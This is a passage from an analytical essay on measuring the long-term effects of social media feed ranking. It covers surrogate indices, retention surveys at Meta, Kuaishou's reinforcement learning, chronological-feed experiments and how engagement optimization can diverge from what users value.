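Economists developed the standard forecasting method for problems such as job training, where someone has to decide whether to continue a program years before its most important results are known. A *surrogate* is an early measure that stands in for a later one. Doctors, for example, may judge a cancer drug by tumor size before they know how long patients will live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction.

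The method uses two sets of data. The experiment shows who got the change and what they did soon afterwards, but not what they did in the long run. An older set of records shows both the early behavior and the later outcome of other people, without any information about the change. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early signals and from each person's background.
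2. Use the model to predict the later outcome of everyone in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In symbols,

index = E(later outcome | early signals, background)

estimated long-run effect = average index in treatment group − average index in control group

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training program that California had tested at four sites. They built the index with data from three sites and applied it to the fourth, Riverside. Using only employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters, they got an estimate close to the program's actual effect over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the actual outcomes, because the index excludes later changes in people's lives that happened for unrelated reasons.

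The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that nothing hidden determines who gets the treatment, which an A/B test ensures by assigning users at random. The second, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early signals. Users with the same signals and background must therefore have the same expected outcome, whether or not they got the treatment. The third, *comparability*, is that the early signals predict the later outcome equally well in the old records and in the experiment.

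A company can't check surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the later outcome. It has to run at least a few long experiments to find out whether its index works.

### When a change raises clicks by deception

Suppose a news app wants to predict on how many days its users will be active over the next six months. In its old records, people who clicked on more articles in their first two weeks were active on more days later, and the model is

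predicted active days = 80 + 0.5 × clicks

The app then tests headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. Clicks rise from 40 per user to 44, so the average index rises from 100 days to 102, and the app adopts the new headlines. But the articles disappoint people, who learn to distrust the headlines. After six months they have been active on 97 days, against 100 in the control group.

Clicks predicted return in the old records because people who clicked had usually found an article they wanted. The new headlines also get clicks from people who haven't. They reduce trust too, which affects return but is not measured by the number of clicks, so the surrogacy assumption is false.

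A second signal helps. Suppose the app also counts how many articles people read to the end, and its model becomes

predicted active days = 80 + 0.1 × clicks + 0.8 × articles finished

The control group finishes 20 articles, so its prediction is still 100 days. The group with misleading headlines finishes only 17, which gives 80 + 4.4 + 13.6 = 98. The forecast now correctly shows a loss, but the loss is a third too small because some of the distrust doesn't show up in either signal. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which a clickbait ad attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. They recommend using several signals for this reason, and compare relying on one to judging a school by a single test that teachers can prepare pupils for.

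Even signals that carry the whole effect of a change can mislead if something else influences both early and later behavior. For example, people with a lot of free time click more this week and also return more next month. Clicks therefore predict return in ordinary records, partly because of free time. A change that makes people click more doesn't give them more free time, so a forecast based on those records will be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that short-term engagement could even rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

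Early signals are also harder to use when a change is permanent. A training course ends, so its graduates' early careers may reflect most of its effect. But a new ad layout keeps affecting people after the test ends, and their behavior in the first two weeks can't reflect ads they haven't seen yet. Most changes to a platform are permanent, so Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

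Participants at their workshop said that ranking changes on social media can take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as ads blindness, it reaches about 15% of its final size after one week and 28% after two. A company can correct for slow growth by multiplying the early effect by a conversion factor, but it can't use such a factor to predict that the effect will change sign.

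### How often the forecasts are right

Netflix has checked its forecasts against longer tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether an index based on 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusion as measuring the effect over 63 days, for each of 1,098 variants of the company's personalization software. The index used only the early daily values of the outcome they wanted to predict.

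Conclusions based on the index matched the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were significant improvements over 63 days and none were significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the significant improvements.

The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most variants had no significant effect on either measure. The two would have agreed more than two-thirds of the time even if they had been unrelated. The 63-day result is also an average that includes the 14 days already used to compute the index. Two months is short compared with the year or two that Facebook's tests of notifications and clickbait penalties ran.

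Netflix's team could accept the errors because shorter tests would let it run up to four times as many tests. The team calculated that running about 53% more tests would make up for the improvements that the index misses, provided that the extra tests require few resources and yield good ideas at the same rate.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence over a longer period. An index that used more than a month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from the real effect on revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

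The experts at the workshop were wary of elaborate indices. They often found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, the early effect on the metric they cared about. They also said managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved.

They preferred to learn the link between early and later effects from past experiments rather than from ordinary records, because random assignment removes the problem of free time. Google's ads team did something similar with its three-month studies. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals in its index, and few companies have enough. The long experiments they do have are also a biased selection, because teams stop tests that are going badly, which leaves little information about harmful changes. This is a problem for the self-correction claim, because harmful changes are the ones a company most needs to forecast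 correctly.

An index can also stop predicting long-run return once employees try to raise it. In one participant's example, a company finds from past tests that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to be using the product at 60 days.

### Asking people whether they will come back

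The news app's clicks were a poor signal because they didn't show what people thought of the articles. Platforms can ask them directly in a survey. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, while other models did not. The result depended on the wording of the question and on how the platform defined retention. When they published the paper in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention.

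Meta has since published *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a survey on a large social media platform. Immediately after recommending a video, the platform asked some users how likely they were to come back to the app for similar posts. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. It also asked separate samples of users two better-known questions, whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

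The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their basic model already used a lot of data, including each person's activity over the previous 28 days and on the day of the survey. They added the answer to one survey question at a time. The table shows accuracy, the share of correct predictions, and *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a random person who returned a higher score than a random person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

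| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

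Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Five percentage points is a lot for a single answer about a single video. But people may base their answer on their habits. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are very likely to return, even if they didn't care for the video. That would explain why AUC rose most for people with little history, since the model had little other information about their habits. So the table shows that the answer predicts return, but not that showing people different videos would make them return more often.

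Meta's researchers trained a model to predict how any user would answer the survey question about any video, and used it to adjust the ranking. They raised a video's score by a fixed amount if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%. If the chance was below 38%, they lowered the score, with larger cuts for smaller chances. Videos in between kept their old scores. They set the upper limit so that about 80% of the raised videos would get a positive answer. They accepted more mistakes among the lowered videos, only about 60% of which would get a negative answer.

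In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004% to 0.056%, so the effect is probably real but could be close to zero. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. People also skipped slightly fewer videos and liked slightly more.

Complaints also fell on another platform after it trained a model on survey answers. User reports dropped by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% (*USM*, 2024). These figures don't show whether people came back more often.

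A small gain in sessions after two weeks might later grow or shrink. If it follows the one-month pattern that the workshop participants described, it would eventually be several times larger. But when Pinterest tested badges, the effect on daily active users fell from 7% at first to 2.5% later. *Retentive Relevance* has "Long-Term User Value" in its subtitle, but it states that next-day predictions and a 14-day test do not by themselves establish any longer-run effect on user value.

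### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a second survey, on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. The survey asks a random sample of people "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from one to five. Meta used the answers to check its old rules for guessing people's interests and found that the rules had a *precision* of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half the videos they identified as matching a viewer's interests did so according to that viewer.

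A model trained on the answers did better. Its precision was 63.2%, and its *recall*, the share of matching videos it identified, was 66.1%, up from 45.4%. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

These figures also show how poor the old rules were. All three are consistent only if about 39% of the videos matched people's interests, or about 390 out of every 1,000. The old rules found fewer than 180 of those. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules.

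Meta now modestly boosts videos that the model predicts are a strong match and demotes those it predicts are a weak one. It also uses the predictions earlier, to find candidates for the feed. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the tests lasted.

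This is hard to reconcile with *Retentive Relevance*, where almost the same question about interests did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return. The two results can both be right. A person's opinion of one video may be too small a part of their day to help predict whether they return the next day, but choosing better videos for them hundreds of times could still make them return more often. Meta could settle this by publishing the size of the retention gain.

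Using surveys to choose content is "far from pervasive," according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with people who design platforms. Surveys take effort to design, produce inconsistent answers and interrupt people, so many companies use them only to follow general sentiment. Pinterest goes further and evaluates new models before launch by asking people about qualities such as inspiration and relevance.

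### Training software on return visits

A company can also train its software directly on whether people come back, without using a survey. But it is hard to tell which of the hundreds of videos someone watched influenced whether they returned. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, approached this problem with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones lead to rewards. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's method.

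Kuaishou already predicted eight responses to each video, such as watching it for a long time or leaving a comment. Each time someone requests more videos, the new software chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. When the person leaves and later reopens the app, the software learns how long they were away. It tries to minimize

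total time away = T₁ + 0.95 × T₂ + 0.95² × T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap before the next visit, T₂ the gap after that, and so on.

Suppose one set of weights leads to gaps of 10, 30 and 40 hours between visits, and another to gaps of 16, 20 and 24. Software that minimized only the time to the next visit would choose the first set. Kuaishou's software would choose the second, because it also counts later gaps, each weighted 5% less than the one before. Over three gaps, the weighted totals are 74.6 hours for the first set and 56.7 for the second. In a simulation built from the app's data, a simplified version that took later visits into account brought people back sooner on average than one that used only the next visit.

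The software learns slowly from return visits because they can happen hours or days later. Cai and colleagues therefore also reward it for immediate watch time, likes, comments and shares, assuming that people who do more of these things tend to return sooner. The same assumption failed in the news app example. The software also caps each gap at three times its expected length, so a very long absence counts as no worse than a fairly long one.

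Kuaishou compared this system with its previous method of tuning the weights. After about 100 days, people were opening the app 0.45% more often and daily active users were up by 0.2%. The share who came back the next day was up by 0.053%, and the share who came back after a week by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for the first 80 days and quickly for the next 20. Because the system was still learning during that time, we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from better recommendations and how much from lasting changes in people's habits.

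Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, chose a narrower signal. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the company's software to predict whether someone would save a Pin and then look at it again. A return counts if the person opens the saved Pin within a week or scrolls past it in their own collection on the same day. People who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days over the following month, but the researchers concede that this may be only because active people do everything sooner.

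They therefore tested the new ranking on about 12 million users for two months in 2025, with a control group of the same size. Active users rose by 0.1%, saves by 0.94% and total time on Pinterest by 0.39%. The new version also used data on how often other people had returned to each Pin, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the new target.

The ranking also changed what people saved. Saves rose most for topics people often revisit, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to fall for finance, health and quotes. Health, parenting and craft projects had high save rates but low rates of return, which the researchers link to the real-life practice these topics require. Someone who learns a saved stretching exercise and never needs to look it up again has got what they wanted, but Pinterest's software counts that Pin as a failure.

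### How well this captures long-term value

All these systems are meant to look beyond immediate engagement, but most of the tests measured whether users returned over days or weeks. Cai and colleagues write that retention commonly means coming back the next day. Kuaishou was still measuring results over a short period in August 2026, when *SWIM* reported a seven-day test of new software for choosing which list of videos to show.

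| System | Length of test | Change in return | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's question about returning | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% | Not given |
| Kuaishou's reinforcement learning | More than 100 days | Daily active users +0.2% | Not given |
| Kuaishou's *SWIM* | 7 days | Seven-day retention +0.048% | +0.351% |
| Pinterest's revisit model | Two months | Active users +0.10% | +0.39% |

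In both tests that report time spent, the percentage increase in time spent was several times the increase in return. Kuaishou's users average more than two hours a day in the app, so the *SWIM* change added at least 25 seconds a day. The figures don't measure whether people would consider that extra time well spent.

Surveys seem better suited to answering that, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Participants at Cunningham's workshop had often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether someone liked a post and asking whether it was "good for the world." Several said that it is hard to get people to choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it barely separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answer options, which ranged from "not good" and "good"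 up to "absolutely outstanding."

"Worth your time" may therefore predict next-day return poorly partly because of its answer scale. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answer can't predict much. But the question can still be useful for other purposes. When Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Predicted survey answers are also rough. At the one workshop platform that reported a figure, their correlation with real answers was about 0.2. At that correlation, showing people only the 10% of videos with the highest predicted ratings would raise the average real rating by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with choosing videos at random. Several platforms noted that their predictions worked better for some topics and users than for others.

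Companies also choose which question to ask. Several platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings until they found one whose answers matched the quality scores they already used. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The wording affects what the ranking rewards, even though every answer comes from a user.

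Meta's researchers preferred their question about returning because it predicted return. People's average answers to that question and to "worth your time" had a correlation of 0.63 within the same type of content, so ranking by either question will often favor the same videos. Where the two disagree, a company that judges its surveys by next-day return has a reason to drop the "worth your time" question.

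## Ranking by engagement also raises retention

Meta, Kuaishou and Pinterest put a lot of work into better ranking signals, which raised retention by a fraction of a percent. Removing engagement ranking has a much larger effect. Several companies have kept some users on a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first, and those users spend far less time on the service. If ranking by engagement simply wore people out, those users should spend more time on it.

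### Feeds without ranking

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where several platforms said they run such tests long term. Time spent and retention were substantially lower without ranking, and the gap lasted for months or years.

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher switched off nearly all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021) reported on a leaked company document about the test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the details. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts. They also scrolled further to find something interesting, so they saw more ads and Facebook earned more money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 document, probably about the same test, in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. The two accounts can both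 be right if people scrolled more but spent less time reading and commenting.

The extra revenue resembles the effect of the Bing bug. Facebook kept ranking its feed anyway, so it was not simply maximizing that month's ad sales.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent less time and did less on both Facebook and Instagram, according to the summary in George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Cunningham and colleagues put the average fall in time spent over three months at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's CSMaP, reports that those with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American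 user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. These figures imply that the chronological feed cut time spent by about 21% (1.37/1.73), close to the 20% Cunningham and colleagues give for Facebook.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the 20% loss and the 3% loss from 2018. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that the number of daily users responds slowly, with half the effect appearing after a month. If time spent responds at the same rate, about a fifth of the effect would appear in ten days, and a 3% loss at that point would grow to roughly 15%.

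Twitter ran a much longer test. When it began ranking its timeline in 2016, it kept some users on the old version, which showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the experiment covered 5% of all accounts, and that 1% of all accounts stayed on the old version. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, compared the groups using data from November 2021, about five years after the test began. Cunningham and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this paper, report that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The share of those posts that came close to breaking Twitter's rules on abuse was about 8% higher. Because the group saw fewer posts overall, it still saw about a third fewer of these borderline posts (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

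*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an even harsher test, an experiment with eight million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok in which some users got videos in random order. Over a month, those users spent 35% less time on the app than the control group, which averaged close to seven hours. Short-video apps depend on ranking more than most services do, because people open them without knowing what they want to see.

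The effect seems weaker on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, although it was not the default. When these users were moved to the ranked feed, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those kept on the chronological feed. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. For users moved from the ranked to the chronological feed, it fell by 0.06, which could be chance.

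The difference between the two results may be due to chance, since their margins of error overlap. But there is a reason to expect a smaller effect when ranking is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people follow new accounts because of the ranked feed and keep following them after switching to a chronological one. The earlier ranking therefore still partly determines what they see.

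These public figures mostly measure time spent or posts seen. The claim that ranking makes people come back on more days rests mainly on what unnamed practitioners said at the workshop. A chronological feed that cuts time spent by a fifth probably also affects how often people return, but nobody has published a figure for daily active users on such a feed that would show how large the effect is.

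### What the chronological feed takes away

Users with ranked feeds in these tests got the company's full ranking, which uses much more than predictions of clicks and comments. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015, though Ravi Iyer said in the same interview that engagement is still the dominant part. A Lawfare commentary co-written by Instagram employees lists other inputs to rankings, including how recent a post is and how people answer surveys.

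Turning off the ranking therefore also removes the quality terms. In Facebook's 2018 test, people saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. The researcher noted that Facebook normally cuts the reach of such posts "massively" because people complain about their quality. In the 2020 study, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. People may have spent less time on the platforms partly because of these low-quality posts, which a ranking based only on engagement would also have let through.

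The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety, so they were not purely chronological either. To separate the effect of engagement predictions from that of the other parts of the ranking, a company would need to compare users who see the newest posts first, users whose feeds are ranked by engagement predictions alone, and users who get the full ranking. Facebook's holdout group, whose ranking left out most quality terms, is closest to the second of these. Its users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

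Bluesky is a social network that lets anyone write a ranking algorithm, so outsiders can test feeds there themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election. A feed ranked by engagement showed people more political posts and more moral outrage. A chronological feed and a feed that limited extreme posts showed less of both and gave people a positive experience. This suggests that the big platforms' rankings owe some of their advantage to things other than engagement. Ranking may also matter less on a small network, where there are fewer posts to sort.

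### How clicks can help and then hurt

Ranking by predicted engagement can be much better than not ranking at all, even if relying on it too heavily drives people away. Suppose a feed has room for 10 of the day's 100 posts. Of the 100, 63 are dull, 35 are good and 2 have misleading headlines. People click on 2% of the dull posts they see, 10% of the good ones and 15% of the misleading ones. Each good post in the feed adds one point to a user's readiness to return, each misleading post subtracts one, and dull posts have no effect.

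| Feed | Dull | Good | Misleading | Expected clicks | Readiness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| Predicted clicks, with a penalty for misleading headlines | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Predicted clicks alone | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.10 | 6 |

The penalty in the middle row is six percentage points, which lowers a misleading post's score from 15 to 9, just below a good post's. Removing the penalty raises clicks by 10%, so the change would win an ordinary A/B test, but readiness to return falls from 10 to 6. Both ranked feeds still beat the chronological one.

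If the company keeps the penalty the same but doubles the weight on clicks, misleading posts again rank above good ones, because a good post scores 20 and a misleading one scores 30 − 6 = 24. As the weight on clicks increases from zero, retention first rises because dull posts disappear, then falls because misleading posts push out good ones. Chronological tests compare a weight of zero with the company's current weight, so they can't show whether the current weight is past the point where retention peaks.

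A company that set its click weight slightly too high for retention would also have trouble noticing. Suppose retention is highest at a click weight of 10 and the loss grows with the square of the distance from that weight. If no ranking at all (a weight of 0) lowers retention by 20%, a weight of 12 lowers it by only 0.8% (20% × 0.2²). If the effect takes a month to reach half its full size, about a quarter of that loss would appear in a two-week test, while the gain in clicks would be visible within days. A team rewarded for clicks could take many such steps before anyone could show that users were leaving.

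Companies can also move the peak by choosing better actions to predict. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that effortful or deliberate actions tend to be more valuable for long-term retention. For example, they said a long comment is more valuable than a short one, and a repost with added text more valuable than a bare repost. They also considered saving a post, following its author and signing up for an event to be good signs.

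Ranking by predicted saves would help with misleading headlines. If people save 1% of the good posts they see, 0.2% of the misleading ones and 0.1% of the dull ones, this ranking would fill the feed with good posts without needing a penalty for misleading ones. The drawback is less data, since people in this example click on good posts ten times as often as they save them.

Cunningham and colleagues offer only one piece of public evidence for this pattern, YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, and YouTube gave no retention figure for it. People may also put effort into engaging with a post because they are arguing. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares, and two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they rank political and health posts.

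The right weight for each action is hard to work out. Records of ordinary use can mislead, and each combination of weights would need a large, long experiment, so companies test only a few. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to choose the weights.

### Have platforms gone past the peak?

Experiments that slightly change an engagement-ranked feed suit this question better than those that abolish it. The largest, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,386 Americans and ran for six months from September 2024. A browser extension took the 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X had already chosen for a user and reordered them using one of five new rankings, which were meant to reduce hostility between political camps or add reliable news. Some versions also replaced or added posts.

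Across the five rankings combined, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has found the best trade-off between business and social benefit.

Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had pushed engagement so far that people found the new rankings a relief, while Facebook and Reddit had not. That would put X to the right of the peak and the other two to the left of it or near it. Stray told Stafford that the team doesn't know the reason. Longer posts or added news might have kept people on X for longer, but the rankings that only reordered existing posts also seemed to increase time there. One of the five new rankings, which replaced political posts with ones meant to interest both Republicans and Democrats, reduced time on X.

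All these changes amount to less than half a minute a day, and only on computers. People with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly because of the two rankings that added news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. So the extra time on X is weak evidence that people there were happier.

Removing unpleasant posts can also reduce how much people use a platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Their usage might have recovered later, as it did when Facebook cut notifications. But the drop also fits Cunningham's view that demoting hateful or partisan posts, unlike demoting clickbait, tends to lower retention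 permanently.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), by contrast, describes a campaign on a video platform that raised use by changing at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to the users it targeted. Their total use rose by about 2% that week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. If a change that small can add 2%, the platform's ranking had not been maximizing use. However, use at night rose by nearly 15%, which many people might not consider an improvement.

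### What long tests leave out

Companies decide which of their experiments the public hears about. Twitter told Slate that every measure of engagement and attention had gone up with its ranked timeline, but wouldn't say by how much (*Twitter's New Order*, 2017). Moehring, in a paper on Reddit's feed, blames the lack of evidence largely on platforms' reluctance to share data and experiments with outsiders. Stray told Hendrix that companies don't discuss such results with each other either, for competitive reasons, so smaller platforms may not know them.

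Companies have good reason to publish tests in which treating users better was profitable, and to withhold any in which an irritating feature was still raising retention after two years. Leaks only partly correct for this bias, because most leaked evidence comes from Facebook and stops in 2021.

The results on chronological feeds are less vulnerable to this problem than the reports of short-term gains that turned into losses. The chronological-feed results come from leaked documents, academics and several companies, and nearly all show an effect in the same direction. Most of the reports of later losses are brief accounts from Facebook and YouTube, without margins of error. The evidence that ranking by engagement raises use is therefore stronger than the evidence on how often optimizing further for engagement lowers it.

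Long tests also lose people, often the ones who matter most. Suppose a group has 50 heavy users who spend 60 minutes a day on an app and 50 light users who spend 10. A bad change drives away 20 of the light users. Average time among those who remain rises from 35 minutes to 41, although total time has fallen by 6%. Counting those who left as spending zero minutes avoids this mistake, but only if the company tracks accounts. A test that tracks cookies, as Google's did, can't distinguish users who clear their cookies from users who quit.

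Academic experiments can also miss people who leave a platform, because participants drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the study by Stray and colleagues, just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final one. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. In the X experiment, people who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), though Gauthier and colleagues found that this did not explain their results. Still, people who quit X altogether have little reason to finish a study about it, so the experiment may have missed some of them.

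Even a test with no dropouts doesn't measure effects on participants' friends, and neither did Facebook's no-ads holdout. If everyone moved to a chronological feed and spent 20% less time on it, people would also have less to read from each other, and use might fall further.

Creators can reverse this result by changing what they post. In the example with 100 posts, suppose publishers notice that misleading headlines do well and write four a day instead of two, in place of dull posts. A feed ranked by clicks alone then contains 6 good posts and 4 misleading ones and scores 2, below the original chronological feed's 3.3. An experiment on a small group of users would miss this change, as Facebook's clickbait holdout did.

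A talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, used the launch of Instagram's ranked feed to explain three ways companies can measure these wider effects. A company can change the feed for a whole country and compare it with others. It can divide its network into clusters of people who mostly interact with each other, and change the feed for some clusters. Or it can assign authors instead of viewers to different treatments and see whether they post more or less. All three are harder to run than an ordinary A/B test, partly because few countries are comparable and clusters of friends always overlap a little.

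None of these methods varies what rival services offer, so the measured loss depends on the competition at the time. A company may find that an irritating feed drives away hardly any users because the other apps are just as irritating. When a test gives that feed to only a few people, their friends on the platform also give them a reason to stay. If everyone got it, whole groups of friends might move to a rival together, and the company would lose more users than its test predicted.

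## When people return to something they do not value

Even a test that counted everyone who left, and their friends, would measure only whether people come back. The fourth condition of the self-correction claim is that continued use reflects what users value. If it doesn't, a company could measure retention perfectly, act on every result and still leave its users worse off.

### Four combinations of value and return

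A change to a product can raise or lower what people get out of it, and it can raise or lower how often they return. The table shows the four combinations and what a company does in each if it keeps changes that make people return more often in the long run and drops those that make them return less.

| Value to users | Return visits | Example | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Search results improve, so people search more | Keeps the change |
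| Falls | Fall | A radio service plays more ads, and listeners leave | Drops it |
| Rises | Fall | A tool helps people stop when they meant to | Drops it |
| Falls | Rise | People check an app compulsively, or for fear of being left out | Keeps it |

The company decides correctly in the first two rows. Facebook's experiments with notifications and clickbait probably belong there, since the right decision became clear after a long enough wait. In the other two rows, a longer test doesn't help, because value and return still move in opposite directions.

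In the third row, users miss out on improvements. A dating app, for example, loses two users whenever it makes a lasting match. The fourth row is the bigger problem for the self-correction claim because the company's figures improve when it harms people, and retention data can show harm only when the harm drives people away.

Nobody has published how many product changes fall in each row. To count them, a company would need a good measure of value, and with that it wouldn't have to rely on retention.

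### When a product changes what people want

Products can change what people want, which the table does not account for. Google found that months of poor ads made people less willing to look at any ads, and the lost clicks gave it a reason to care. If a product instead makes people want more of what it offers, the company gains, and any problem would not show up in its retention figures.

Suppose the users of a news app open it on 20 days a month. For six months the company shows one group more celebrity gossip and another group more chess lessons, while a holdout group keeps the old feed. People in the first two groups acquire a taste for what they see and come to open the app on 22 days a month. Most of the chess players are glad they took up the game, but many of the gossip readers wish they had never started. The company sees active days rise by 10% in both groups and launches both changes.

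If the company gave all three groups the same feed at the end, as in Google's post-period method, it could see whether people had changed, but not whether the change was good for them. Google's analysts could consider ads sightedness, a learned increase in clicking on ads, a good sign because they had separate ratings of the ads' quality. They could not have known from clicks alone whether people had learned that ads were useful or had just become easier to distract.

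Surveys may not settle the matter either, because someone who has acquired a taste for gossip can sincerely give it five stars. Surveying the holdout group instead may not help, because those people haven't learned to enjoy chess and might give both feeds low ratings. Someone has to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count, because an experiment can't measure that.

This argument concerns the limits of retention data. It doesn't show that platforms often make people want more of what they offer, or that people usually regret it when that happens. Retention figures would look equally good whether harmful changes of this kind were rare or common, so finding out how common they are requires other evidence.

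### A model of impulse and reflection

People who act partly on impulse can also return to something they don't value much, even if their tastes haven't changed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. They assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so anything that goes wrong in their model comes from treating behavior as a guide to what people want, not from greed.

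In the model, a person decides on reflection whether to open an app, looking ahead to how the whole session is likely to go. Once inside, they view one item after another. After each item they may go straight to the next on impulse. Only if they don't do so can they stop to consider whether to leave. Four quantities describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item, judged on reflection, while the person still wants to be there.
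- *W* is the value of whatever else they could do in the time that an item takes.
- *q*, the *span*, is the chance after each item that they still want more. On average they want 1/(1 − q) items.
- *p*, the *moreishness*, is the chance that they go on to the next item on impulse.

Once the person has had enough, further items are worth nothing to them, and each one costs them W in lost time. On average they view p/(1 − p) of these unwanted items before they manage to leave, so

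items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the person doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

For example, suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the person wants ten items and gains 1 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Items viewed | Net value |
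|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
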